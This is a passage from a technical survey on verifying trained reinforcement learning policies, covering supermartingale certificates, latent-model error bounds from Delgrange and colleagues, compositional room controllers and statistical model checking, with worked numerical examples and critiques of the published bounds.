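Bacci and Parker extended the approach to policies that choose actions at random, in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The probability of an action can then vary within a box. If the network pushes right with probability 0.6 at one edge and 0.7 at the other, the transition gets the range from 0.6 to 0.7, and the result is an interval MDP. Continuous disturbances, such as wind, also lead to an interval MDP, because the chance of moving from one box to another depends on the position within the first. The equations for robust MDPs then give lower and upper bounds on the true value, with or without a discount factor.

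Other researchers have followed neural controllers over many steps without probabilities. Marzari and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Everett and others that bounds the network with linear functions to enclose all the states the controlled system can reach. These enclosures also loosen over time. Marzari and colleagues note that even checking a single decision over a whole region is NP-hard. In the worst case, the number of cuts therefore grows exponentially with the size of the network.

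### Certificate functions

A certificate function can prove a bound without following runs step by step. Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger developed neural-network certificates for neural controllers in random environments. Their method uses supermartingales, quantities whose expected next value is never higher than their current value.

For a reach-avoid objective, let C be a function on states, x′ the random next state under the policy, ε a positive number and β a number above 1. The conditions, from a 2023 paper by Žikelić and others, are:

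- C(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- C(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state;
- C(x) ≥ β at every unsafe state;
- E[C(x′)] ≤ C(x) − ε at every state outside the target where C(x) is below β.

If they hold, the system reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β. We can show this by stopping each run when it reaches the target or when C reaches β. Until then, C falls by at least ε per step on average. Since C starts at 1 or below and cannot become negative, a run stops after at most 1/ε steps on average. The expected value of C when the run stops is still at most 1, so by Markov's inequality C has reached β with probability at most 1/β. All other runs reach the target without entering an unsafe state, because C is at least β in every unsafe state.

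For example, C for the retry arm can be 0 at the goal, 1 at start and β at the failed state. The last condition at start is then 0.1β + 0.6 ≤ 1 − ε, so β can be as large as 4 − 10ε. With ε = 0.01, β is 3.9 and the proven lower bound on the success probability is 0.744. As ε tends to 0, the bound tends to the true probability, 0.75.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives the same bound, 1 − 1/β, for systems that change continuously in time. The condition then applies to the expected rate of change of C instead of its change over one step. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) extends the approach to requirements about repetition, such as returning to a dock infinitely often.

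If the target is a failure, any non-negative function that passes the undiscounted upper test at every state is an upper bound on the probability of ever failing. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) finds that neural networks can give tighter bounds than linear functions, and that adding neurons can tighten them further.

### Training a certificate and checking it everywhere

Finding C by hand is difficult for a neural policy. According to *VeRecycle* (2025), the state of the art is to train a network and use counterexamples to correct it. The training program samples states and penalises the network wherever it violates a condition. A separate program then checks the conditions over the whole space. If it finds a violation, it adds the state where the violation occurs to the training data, and training continues until the check succeeds or the engineer stops it.

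Since training uses only a finite sample, the proof depends entirely on the check. One method tests the conditions on a grid of points and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let L_C, L_f and L_π be the constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. Moving from a grid point to a state at distance τ changes C(x) by at most L_C · τ and the expected next value by at most L_C · L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ. If the fourth condition holds at the grid point with an extra margin of

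L_C · (1 + L_f · (1 + L_π)) · τ,

then the decrease also holds at every state within distance τ.

Suppose the constants are 10 for the certificate, 1 for the dynamics and 2 for the policy, and the available margin is 0.04. Then τ can be at most 0.001. If each state variable ranges from 0 to 1 and distance means the largest difference in any variable, the grid needs 500 points per variable. That is 250,000 points with two variables and over 60 billion with four.

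High probabilities make this harder. To prove a probability of 0.999999, C must rise from 1 to a million between the initial and the unsafe states, which usually means a large Lipschitz constant. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) uses the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. It also lists alternatives to the grid, namely branch and bound, and solvers that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) instead propagates ranges of inputs through the network, and illustrates the result with a neural controller for an inverted pendulum.

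Marzari and colleagues remark that learned certificates shift the work of verification rather than remove it. The engineer no longer has to follow the system over many steps, but has to verify a second network, the certificate, as well as the policy.

### The discounted conditions

With discounting, the conditions become the one-sided tests for finite models, applied at every point of a continuous space. To prove a lower bound on the discounted reach-avoid value, we need a bounded function l such that

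- l(x) ≤ 1 on the target;
- l(x) ≤ 0 on the unsafe set;
- l(x) ≤ γ · E[l(x′)] everywhere else.

The discounted value at x is then at least l(x). An upper bound on a discounted failure value requires a non-negative function u with u(x) ≥ 1 on the failure set and u(x) ≥ γ · E[u(x′)] elsewhere.

The lower bound no longer needs a separate ε, because discounting supplies the decrease. If we write C = 1 − l, the third condition becomes

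E[C(x′)] ≤ C(x) − ((1 − γ)/γ) · l(x),

so C falls on average wherever the claimed value l is positive. For a goal, such a certificate also gives a lower bound on the plain probability, but a weaker one. For the retry arm at γ = 0.99, no discounted certificate can prove more than 0.732. If a task always succeeds but takes 1,000 steps, the best provable bound is 0.00004 at γ = 0.99 and 0.990 at γ = 0.99999. But with the higher γ, C may fall by only about 0.00001 per step, and the check must be precise enough to detect this.

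When the target state is a failure such as a crash, the discounted condition is easier to satisfy than the undiscounted one, but it bounds only the probability of crashing by a deadline, not of ever crashing.

Neither the conditions of Žikelić and others nor those of Abate and colleagues contain a discount factor. It is unclear whether anyone has published work that uses the discounted conditions in neural certificates for trained policies.

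Abate and colleagues build an undiscounted certificate from a discounted value function. In the simplest case, the policy reaches the target with probability 1, stays there, and receives a reward of 1 at every step in it. Subtracting the value function from its largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), gives a function that is 0 on the target and falls on average at each step outside it. This function equals (1 − D)/(1 − γ), where D is the discounted reachability value. Their theorems cover all requirements in linear temporal logic, as well as continuous state spaces, but only for policies that meet the requirement with probability 1.

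This suggests that a trained value network could serve as a candidate certificate for a separate program to check. Abate and colleagues have not yet tested this with a learned value function. Their experiments use a small grid world, where they solve the Bellman equation directly, check the conditions and confirm the probabilities with PRISM.

Errors in a learned network could easily hide the required decrease. If the mean time to the target is at most H, the theorem guarantees a decrease of at least (1 − γ) · γ^(H−1) per step. At γ = 0.99, this is 0.0037 for H = 100 but only 0.0000004 for H = 1,000. The value function can be as large as 100.

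### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | Size in the examples | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced chain | Finite model; any network that depends only on the current state | 27,856 states, from an MDP with 156,579 | The probability itself, up to numerical error |
| Cells | Continuous model and a network whose outputs a program can bound | 2 or 4 state variables, 7 steps, up to 225,000 boxes | An upper bound on failure within the deadline, for every start in a box |
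| Neural certificate | Continuous model and bounds on the certificate, dynamics and policy | Inverted pendulum | A bound with no deadline, for all initial states |
| Value network | Training runs only | No limit from checking, since there is none | Nothing |

Checking the induced chain gives the clearest answer, because it can show either that a policy meets a requirement or that it violates one. With cells, a high upper bound may mean that the policy is dangerous or that the cells are too large. If the search for a certificate fails, the policy may be unsafe, or the certificate network may be too small or the grid too coarse.

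The effect of the policy network's size also depends on the verification method. The bridge policy has four hidden layers of 512 neurons, but the program only had to evaluate it once per state. Bacci and Parker's policies have three layers of 64 neurons, and their program had to bound the outputs over whole regions. For a grid check of a certificate, the policy's Lipschitz constant matters more than its number of neurons, so a small network whose outputs change sharply with its inputs can be harder to verify than a large, smooth one.

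An engineer can round a continuous model's variables to make it finite and then build the chain, but the exact result applies only to the rounded model. The sepsis model is an extreme case. Its creators grouped about 17,000 patients into 716 clinical states and estimated the transition probabilities from treatments between 2001 and 2012. The range from 0.633 to 0.8751 applies only to that model, and its creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.

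## Checking a trained policy through a learned finite model

The methods in the previous section need the transition probabilities or the equations behind them. Often an engineer has only a simulator or the machine itself, which takes an action and returns the next state. Delgrange and colleagues have worked on this case since 2021. They record runs of a trained policy, learn a finite MDP from the recordings and check a version of the policy in that MDP. They compute discounted reachability values, and they need the discount because their error bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

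### From a network to a finite model

One of their test problems is CartPole, the pole-balancing cart from the previous section. Its state consists of four numbers, the positions and speeds of the cart and the pole. The procedure has four stages.

1. Train a policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Run the policy, record what happens and train further networks on the recordings. These networks define a finite MDP, called the latent model, and a new policy for it, called the distilled policy.
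3. Compute the discounted value of the distilled policy in the latent model.
4. Estimate how much the latent model differs from the environment, and turn the estimate into a bound on the error in the value.

An encoder turns each real state into a short string of bits, called its latent state. With 9 bits there are 512 latent states, few enough for any model checker. Delgrange and colleagues reserve some of the bits for labels, such as whether the pole has fallen, and copy these directly from the real state. A real state is therefore a failure state exactly when its latent state is a failure state. If the actions are continuous, such as the force of a motor, another network translates each latent action into a real one.

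The distilled policy can run in both the latent model and the real environment. In the latent model, it induces a finite Markov chain that a program can solve. In the real environment, the encoder supplies the latent state at each step, the policy picks a latent action, and the machine carries out the real action it translates to. The error bound compares the same policy in these two settings.

### Reward loss and transition loss

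The reward loss is the average absolute difference between the real reward and the latent model's reward. The transition loss L does the same for next states. It is the average of

d(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a))

over the states s and actions a that occur when the distilled policy runs in the real environment, weighted by how often they occur. Here φ is the encoder and P̄ contains the latent model's transition probabilities. φP(· | s, a) is the distribution of the latent state that follows action a in the real state s.

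The distance d is the Wasserstein distance, which depends on the distances between latent states. For a finite latent model, Delgrange and colleagues set the distance between any two different states to 1, which makes d the total variation distance.

Suppose the retry arm now gets a new part one step after each success or drop. In reality, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.28, drops the part with probability 0.10 and otherwise leaves it in place. The latent model has the right three states but uses probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for these outcomes. The distance d is 0.02 at start and 0 elsewhere. The arm spends about 72% of its steps at start, so the transition loss is 0.0145.

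### The error bound

Let V be the discounted value of the distilled policy in the real environment and V̄ its value in the latent model. For reachability and reach-avoid objectives, Delgrange and colleagues prove that

average of |V(s) − V̄(φ(s))| ≤ γL / (1 − γ),

with the average taken over the same visited states. This looks like the earlier bound on model errors, but that one used the largest error at any state, and L is only an average.

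To see why an average is enough, let D be the average gap on the left. The gap is 0 at a target state, because the labels agree. At any other state, it is at most γ times the average gap at the next real states, plus γ times the distance d at the current state. If the environment has settled into a steady pattern, the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so the average gap one step later is also D. Averaging over all visited states then gives D ≤ γD + γL, which rearranges to the bound.

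For the retry arm at γ = 0.99, the objective of succeeding before dropping the part has a value from the start state of 0.718 in reality and 0.732 in the latent model. The gap averages about 0.010 over all visited states. The bound is 1.43, even though the latent model is nearly right.

For general discounted returns, the bound is (L_R + γKL) / (1 − γ), where L_R is the reward loss and K limits how much the latent model's returns can differ between states. Delgrange and colleagues scale rewards to lie between −½ and ½, so K can be as large as 50 at γ = 0.99. Reachability is easier because K is 1 and copying the labels removes the reward loss.

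### Estimating the transition loss from runs

Nobody can compute L directly when the transition probabilities are unknown. An earlier method, the DeepMDP framework of Gelada and others from 2019, got round this by assuming a deterministic environment. Delgrange and colleagues instead estimate a quantity that is never smaller than L. For each recorded transition they take

1 − P̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), a),

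which is 1 minus the probability that the latent model gave to the latent state that actually came next. Then they average over the recording. With probability at least 1 − δ, the averages for both losses are within ε of their true means after

ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

transitions. In their experiments, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.005, which requires about 33,400 transitions. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its usual form assumes independent samples. Successive steps of one run are strongly related, so an engineer who records a single long run would need more.

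At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the loss by 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 in the loss becomes 0.99 in the bound. Estimating the bound to within 0.01 requires about 330 million transitions.

A second difficulty is that the estimate is large in a random environment, even for a perfect model. If a fair coin decides between two next states and the latent model gives each of them probability ½, the transition loss is 0. But every recorded transition contributes ½ to the estimate, because the model gave the state that occurred a probability of only ½. For the retry arm, the estimate is 0.387, while the true loss is 0.0145.

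Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has this defect and expect the true loss to be lower in practice. In their example, a state always moves to a nearby state that shares its latent state. The latent model must then assign some probability to staying in that latent state, and this uncertainty raises the estimate.

The example doesn't support the conclusion, however. If the real transition is deterministic, φP(· | s, a) puts all its probability on one latent state. Its total variation distance from the model's prediction is then 1 minus the probability the model gave that latent state, so the estimate equals the true loss. In the standard CartPole simulator, only the starting position is random, so an estimate of its transition loss made this way is close to the true loss.

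A high true loss does not necessarily mean that the values are wrong. Suppose a cart moves ten centimetres to a dock, one centimetre per step, and starts again after each arrival. The latent model has one state for the whole track and one for the dock. It moves from track to dock with probability 0.1 at each step, which is the right average frequency, but the real cart always stays on the track at nine of the ten positions and always leaves at the tenth. The transition loss is therefore 0.164. At γ = 0.99 this gives a bound of 16.2, yet the value of reaching the dock from the far end of the track is 0.904 for the real cart and 0.908 in the latent model. The model's errors at different positions largely cancel over a run, but the transition loss adds up their sizes.

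### The variational version

The two main papers train the latent model differently. In the 2022 paper by Delgrange and colleagues, the networks form a variational autoencoder, a standard design that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. Training minimises the sum of two terms, the distortion and the rate. The distortion measures how badly the networks reconstruct the recorded states, actions and rewards from the latent ones. The rate measures how far the latent model's prediction is from the encoder's output for the next recorded state.

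The rate uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. The KL divergence is convenient for training, but the error bound uses the total variation distance. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the divergence does not necessarily give the theoretical guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.32, for example, guarantees a distance of at most 0.4. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.0001 through this inequality requires a divergence of at most 0.00000002.

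This kind of training has a well-known failure called posterior collapse, in which the encoder maps nearly all inputs to the same latent state. In one CartPole run, the encoder used only two latent states. A policy that receives the same latent state at every step cannot balance the pole, but the problem would not be apparent from the losses alone. If we ignore labels, a model with a single latent state always predicts the next latent state correctly, so its transition loss is 0. Its reward loss is also tiny in CartPole, because the reward is the same at every step until the pole falls.

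To prevent collapse, Delgrange and colleagues first train mainly for reconstruction and introduce the rate gradually. They also replay recorded transitions unevenly, so that the networks train more often on rarely used latent states.

They tested the method on five standard problems: CartPole, MountainCar (driving an underpowered car out of a valley), Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm), Pendulum and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft with its thrusters). The latent models had 9 to 16 bits (512 to 65,536 states) and two to five actions. The distilled policies eventually achieved about the same return as the original ones. The reward loss stayed low, while the transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most cases.

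According to the paper, these losses are guaranteed to bound the average bisimilarity distance and the difference in value, but this omits the factor γ/(1 − γ) that appears in its theorem. At γ = 0.99, losses of 0.2 to 0.6 give bounds of about 20 to 59.

### The Wasserstein version

In 2023, Delgrange and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance. The new version is trained to minimise a penalised distance between the behaviour of the original policy in the environment and that of the distilled policy in the latent model. The error bound uses the same kind of quantity. The researchers attribute the earlier version's collapse, slow learning and poor estimates of the dynamics mainly to the lack of such a connection between the training objective and the bound. The new version distilled policies up to ten times faster, and its latent models were generally better.

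For CartPole, the latent model had 512 states. The transition loss was 0.400, and the discounted value of failure at γ = 0.99 was 0.0317. For LunarLander, the transition loss was about 0.131.

The table applies the error bound to these losses, along with a sharper bound that adapts the earlier coupling argument to an average loss. At any given step, the probability that the real run and the latent run diverge for the first time is at most L on average, and in the worst case they diverge as early as this limit allows. Only the two losses are results from the paper; the other figures are calculated from the bounds.

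| Model | Transition loss | Bound γL/(1 − γ) | Sharper bound | Actual average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.98 | unknown |
| LunarLander | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.96 | unknown |
| Retry arm, estimated loss | 0.387 | 38.3 | 0.98 | 0.010 |
| Retry arm, true loss | 0.0145 | 1.43 | 0.72 | 0.010 |
| Cart and dock | 0.164 | 16.2 | 0.97 | 0.036 |

Two discounted reachability values cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 39.6 or 13.0 gives no information. The sharper bound is just below 1 and would allow a real failure value anywhere from 0 to almost 1.

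The result depends on the metric. Here, any two distinct latent states are at distance 1, so the Wasserstein distance equals total variation and the bound needs no extra factor. If some states were closer together, the same loss of 0.400 would mean something different, and the bound would need a factor for how quickly the value can change with distance.

The simple bound falls below 1 only when L is less than (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. To guarantee the average value to within 0.01, L would have to be about 0.0001, which is 4,000 times smaller than the CartPole loss. Lowering γ also reduces the bound, but with the CartPole loss of 0.400, γ would have to be below about 0.71. The random clock then allows only 2.5 transitions on average, which is too short for any pole-balancing requirement. For LunarLander the limit is about 0.88, or 7.6 transitions. In general, the bound becomes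 trivial once the clock allows about 1/L transitions on average.

Suppose the CartPole model were perfect, so that 0.0317 was also the real failure value. By the earlier inequality for k steps, the probability of failure within 200 steps would be at most 0.0317/0.99^200, or about 0.24. It would reach this bound if every failure happened at exactly step 200. If the risk were the same at every step, the probability would be 0.064. Reading 0.0317 as a failure rate of about 3% would therefore underestimate the probability by a factor of two under constant risk, and by a factor of more than seven in the worst case.

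Computing the probability of failure within 200 steps directly in the latent model would avoid this mistake. But over 200 steps, a transition loss of 0.400 leaves the real probability as uncertain as the discounted value.

### What the authors use the bounds for

Delgrange and colleagues say their bounds are meant to measure how differently the distilled policy behaves in the environment and in the latent model, so that a model checker's results can carry over to the environment. The published losses are far too large for that, but the theorem can still be used to measure the quality of a latent model. As the losses shrink, so does the largest possible average error, and the theorem shows exactly which quantities a training procedure should reduce.

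They use the losses this way when choosing between latent models of different sizes, looking for the best trade-off between low losses and a high return of the distilled policy in the real environment. The comparison must include the return because, as collapse shows, a coarse model can have a low loss and still be useless. They do not expect the losses to reach zero, since a finite model of a continuous environment always loses some detail.

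They also suggest that distillation could help detect fragile policies. If the distilled policy cannot match the original, the original may depend on tiny differences between states.

### Which policy and which states

Even with a tiny transition loss, the guarantee would cover only the distilled policy, not the network the engineer trained. To rely on it, the engineer would have to deploy the distilled policy with its encoder. Similar returns are weak evidence that the two policies are equally safe. The variational paper averages returns over 30 episodes, which are too few to reveal a rare failure.

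The guarantee also applies only to the average error over visited states. Suppose a delivery robot spends one step in 10,000 at the top of a staircase, where it always falls, and the latent model leaves out the fall. If the model is otherwise perfect, the transition loss is 0.0001 and the bound on the average error is 0.0099. But at the top of the stairs, the latent model gives a failure value of 0 when the real value is 0.99. A good policy rarely visits dangerous states, so errors there hardly affect the average.

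If the policy spends a share ξ(s) of its steps in state s, the gap at s is at most the average gap divided by ξ(s). Delgrange and colleagues use this to show that real states with the same latent state have similar values when the policy visits both often enough. This bound is loose for the state in which a run starts. If episodes last 200 steps and always start in the same state, that state's share is 1/200. To guarantee its value to within 0.01 at γ = 0.99, the transition loss would have to be at most about 0.0000005. In a continuous environment with random starting positions, each state has a share of zero, so the gap can only be bounded on average over starting positions.

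Finally, the theorem assumes that the environment is ergodic, which means that under any policy it keeps returning to all its states and settles into stable long-run frequencies. Training in episodes fits this assumption because each episode ends by leading back to a start state. Without ergodicity, the guarantee applies only to the sets of states in which the system eventually settles. If a robot falls down the stairs and stays there, for example, the guarantee covers only the states at the bottom of the stairs.

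If the environment keeps returning to all its states, as assumed, any failure that can happen under the policy will eventually happen with probability 1, so the undiscounted probability shows only whether failure is possible. A more informative question is whether the system fails before the next reset. This is a reach-avoid question with the reset as the forbidden set, and the theorem covers it.

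### Separate policies for separate rooms

Large environments make both training and checking harder. If a robot receives a reward only when it leaves a building, random exploration will hardly ever find the exit, and training may fail. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) therefore divide the environment into rooms. Their paper, *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, was later retitled *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*.

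A map shows which rooms are connected. Each room is an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, which the robot can explore only through a simulator. For each room and each exit, the robot learns a policy with a reach-avoid objective, which is to leave by that exit without entering a bad state. A planner then decides which exit to take in each room. Rooms that are copies of one another share their policies, so a hospital floor with 100 identical rooms of four doors each needs four policies instead of 400.

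Here the policy runs on the latent model from the start. Training alternates between improving the policy with deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and improving the latent model. The guarantee covers the trained policy itself, so there is no need to check whether a distilled copy behaves like the original.

To build the planner, Delgrange and colleagues construct a small MDP from the map. Its actions are the exits, and the latent models supply the probabilities of leaving each room successfully. The planner needs no access to the networks or to the states inside the rooms.

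Discounted values suit this construction because they multiply. If a robot takes T₁ steps through one room and T₂ through the next, its credit is γ^T₁ · γ^T₂. In the paper's model, the state in which the robot enters a room depends only on the door and on chance, not on what happened before. The expected credit for a route is therefore the product of the rooms' values, with one more factor of γ for each passage between rooms. At γ = 0.99, a route through two rooms with a value of 0.8 each has a value of 0.634, and a route through three rooms with a value of 0.9 each has a value of 0.714, so the planner chooses the three-room route.

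Because no value exceeds 1, errors in the rooms' values at worst add up, so an error of at most 0.02 in each of three rooms changes the value of the route by at most 0.06. The paper's guarantee similarly bounds the error in the whole controller's value using the average errors measured while training the latent models.

The loss in a room depends on where the robot enters it, which depends on a planner that does not exist yet when the robot trains. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate how often the robot would use each door under a planner that chooses exits at random. This lets them reuse the rooms' guarantees for another planner, but the average error may be low even if the error from one door is high. If the robot enters a room through one door in a quarter of its visits under the random planner, the average error for runs that start at that door can be up to four times the overall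 average. The larger error would then apply to a planner that always uses that door.

Shorter tasks reduce one of the earlier difficulties. If crossing a room takes 20 steps instead of 200, the entrance makes up a twentieth of the visited states instead of a two-hundredth, so the bound for the entrance is ten times tighter. But the factor γ/(1 − γ) stays the same because it depends only on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a transition loss of 0.4 in a small room still gives a bound of about 40.

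In the case study, an agent crosses a grid world with moving obstacles to reach a distant location. Deep Q-learning on the whole grid never found a policy that reached the target, even with extra rewards to guide it. The controller built from rooms reached it with high probability, and its observed values were close to the latent models' predictions. This agreement is better evidence of the latent models' accuracy than a bound above 1. But the evidence comes from simulator runs, so it applies to the conditions of those runs and is subject to sampling error.

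## Checking a trained policy from sampled runs alone

In the grid-world case study, some of the best evidence for the controller came from running it and comparing the results with the latent models' predictions. An engineer can also check a controller from such runs alone, without a latent model. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, called statistical model checking. A program simulates the system many times, scores each run, averages the scores and computes a confidence interval around the average. It does not need to list the states, so its memory use does not grow with their number and it can handle models with billions of states.

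### Counting the runs

To estimate a discounted reachability value under a trained policy, the program proceeds as follows.

1. Start the system and let the policy choose the actions.
2. If the run reaches the target after T transitions, stop and record γ^T.
3. If the run has not reached the target after k transitions, stop and record 0.
4. Repeat this n times and average the scores.

Step 3 makes the average slightly too low, because some of the stopped runs would have reached the target later. Each would have scored at most γ^(k+1), which is less than 0.001 at γ = 0.99 and k = 688.

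The other error comes from chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by more than ε with probability at most 2 · exp(−2nε²). Setting this probability to δ gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating the discounted value to within 0.01 with 99% confidence requires about 26,500 runs. If their average is 0.95, the discounted value lies between 0.94 and 0.961 at that confidence level. The extra 0.001 at the upper end allows for runs that would reach the target only after the simulation stops.

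The formula does not involve the number of states, the size of the network or the transition probabilities. The 26,500 runs use at most 18 million transitions, whereas estimating the latent-model bound to within 0.01 took about 330 million.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most widely spread scores possible. If the runs have similar scores, an interval based on their observed spread needs far fewer runs. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), 20 simulations were enough for intervals at most 0.1 wide with 95% confidence. Those simulations took 8,917 seconds with a large language model controlling one of the simulated agents, and about 2 seconds without it. At the slower speed, 26,500 runs would take about 137 days.

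### Ending runs at random

The discounted value V is also the probability of reaching the target before a random deadline, which suggests another estimator. Before each transition, the program ends the run with probability 1 − γ. It scores the run 1 if it reaches the target before that happens and 0 otherwise. The expected score is exactly V, so no cut-off is needed. Every run also ends with probability 1, whatever the policy does. D'Argenio and colleagues, who do not discount, ensure this by excluding models with nontrivial end components.

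At γ = 0.99, runs with a random deadline last at most 99 transitions on average. For the patrol robot, which collides with probability 0.0001 per step, the average is 98, compared with 665 with a fixed cutoff of 688 steps. The random deadline reduces the total for 26,500 runs from 17.6 million transitions to 2.6 million.

However, scores vary more under the second method. If a robot always arrives after 20 steps, every run scores 0.818 under the first method, but under the second a run scores 1 about 82% of the time and 0 otherwise. The first method is therefore better when arrival times vary little, and the second is better when most runs would otherwise continue to the cut-off.

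### What the interval covers

A confidence level of 99% means that if the engineer repeated the procedure many times, at least 99% of the intervals would contain the true value. Testing many policies weakens this guarantee. If the engineer saves 100 versions of a network during training and computes a separate 99% interval for each, at least one interval will miss its true value up to 63% of the time, and picking the version with the best result tends to select one whose estimate is too high. D'Argenio and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted error probability among the tests. If each network is allowed an error probability of 0.0001, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 49,500 runs per network, less than twice as many as before.

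The runs must also match the conditions of use, so the policy should take random exploratory actions only if it will also take them after deployment. The interval applies only to the simulator, which matters when the policy is meant for a real robot, as in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026). If the simulator's next-state distributions are wrong by up to 0.001 in total variation, the earlier bound on model errors allows a further difference of up to 0.099 at γ = 0.99, ten times the statistical error.

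*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, which Gros and others developed for trained networks. The simulator is a formal model of the MDP, written in the modelling language JANI. At each step, the program gets an action from the network and draws the next state from the model. Like COOL-MC, the method treats the network as a black box, but it does not build the induced chain, so it can handle chains too large to store. It still needs a formal model that a program can execute. Researchers have used the method to improve trained policies as well as to check them, and have built it into MoGym, a toolbox that combines training with verification.

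### Runs that might never arrive

Without discounting, a late arrival at the target counts as much as an early one, so cutting a run short can cause a large error. A run's outcome is known once it reaches the target. If the run is cut off before then, however long it has lasted, it might still have reached the target later unless something rules that out.

The program can bound the plain probability by sorting the runs at the cut-off into those that have arrived, those that can no longer arrive and those that are undecided. Apart from sampling error, the plain probability is at least the share that has arrived and at most that share plus the undecided share. For the retry arm, about 0.004% of the runs are undecided after 20 attempts, so the plain probability is as easy to estimate as the discounted value. This relies on knowing that the arm cannot recover a dropped part. For the patrol robot,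 about 90% of the runs are undecided after 1,000 steps, and the bounds are 0.095 and 1.

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates neural policies by running them for 600 steps in 512 parallel environments. It counts unfinished runs as failures, which is the cautious choice when the policy is meant to reach the target. This usually gave more than 2,000 episodes, for which Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error by 0.036 with 99% confidence.

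A cut-off is also safe if the engineer knows that the runs that arrive take at most L steps on average. By Markov's inequality, at most a share L/H of them take more than H steps. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) makes an assumption of this kind for two-player games and cuts runs at 2(L + 1)/ε steps, which changes the probability of arriving by at most ε/2. For L = 20 and ε = 0.01, the cut-off is 4,200 steps. But L has to come from knowledge of the system, not from the average arrival time in shortened runs.

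### Certificates from samples

In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla ask whether samples can prove that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1. The proof would be a ranking supermartingale, a function R that is never negative and falls on average by at least a fixed positive amount at every step outside the target. In a finite MDP, such a function exists exactly when the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. Because the MDP is unknown, a program can only sample transitions and cannot check R directly.

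Their first result is negative. Suppose a robot waits at a gate that opens with probability q at each step, and then drives through to its dock. Let R be 1 at the gate and 0 at the dock. The expected decrease at the gate is q, so R is a valid certificate if q is positive and invalid if q is 0. A program that checks R must tell these cases apart, but they look identical until the gate opens. To see it open with 99% confidence, the program needs

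N ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − q)

samples, which is about 46,000 for q = 0.0001 and 4.6 million for q = 0.000001. Since q can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every such system.

Akshay and colleagues claim the same for learning a certificate, arguing that a learner must first see the rare transition. Their three-state example doesn't show this, because a learner could output the values 2, 1 and 0 without taking any samples, and these form a valid certificate for every positive q. A slightly different example supports their conclusion. Suppose there are two gates, A and B, which each open with probability q. In one system, A leads to B and B leads to the dock, so R must be higher at A. In the other, the order of the gates is reversed, so R must be higher at B. A learner that has seen neither gate open can only guess which system it is in.

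The positive result assumes that the learner knows p_min, a positive lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities, so no possible transition can be arbitrarily rare. The method has three steps.

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from samples. Let η be the sum of all the absolute errors in these estimates.
2. Compute the expected time to the target from each state in the estimated model, and use it as R. In that model, R falls by exactly 1 per step on average.
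3. Check that R is also valid in the real system. If B is the largest value of R, the errors change its expected next value by at most Bη. R therefore still falls by at least 1 − Bη per step, which is positive if η < 1/B.

The role of p_min is to limit B. Let D be the largest number of transitions on a shortest path from any state to the target. From every state, the policy reaches the target within D steps with probability at least p_min^D, so the expected time is at most D/p_min^D. The estimated model may have slightly smaller probabilities, so the proof uses p_min/2 there and asks for an error of at most

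(p_min/2)^D / (2D).

For p_min = 0.1 and D = 5, this is about 0.00000003. The number of samples usually grows with the inverse square of the error, which would mean about 10^15 samples. Akshay and colleagues do not claim the method is efficient and leave open whether the exponential dependence on D is necessary.

In experiments on seven small benchmarks, including the five below, they computed R on one model, changed its transition probabilities slightly to get a second model, and checked R on the second.

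| Benchmark | Error η | Largest value B | Guaranteed decrease | Actual smallest decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Chain | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| Cycle, forward probability 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Cycle, forward probability 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.500 |
| Sparse model with 100 states | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.7 | 0.958 |

The certificate stayed valid on all seven benchmarks, but the guarantee failed on three. The guarantee combines the largest value with the total error, so one rare transition can make it useless. The experiments compare two nearby models and do not test how many samples it takes to get such a model.

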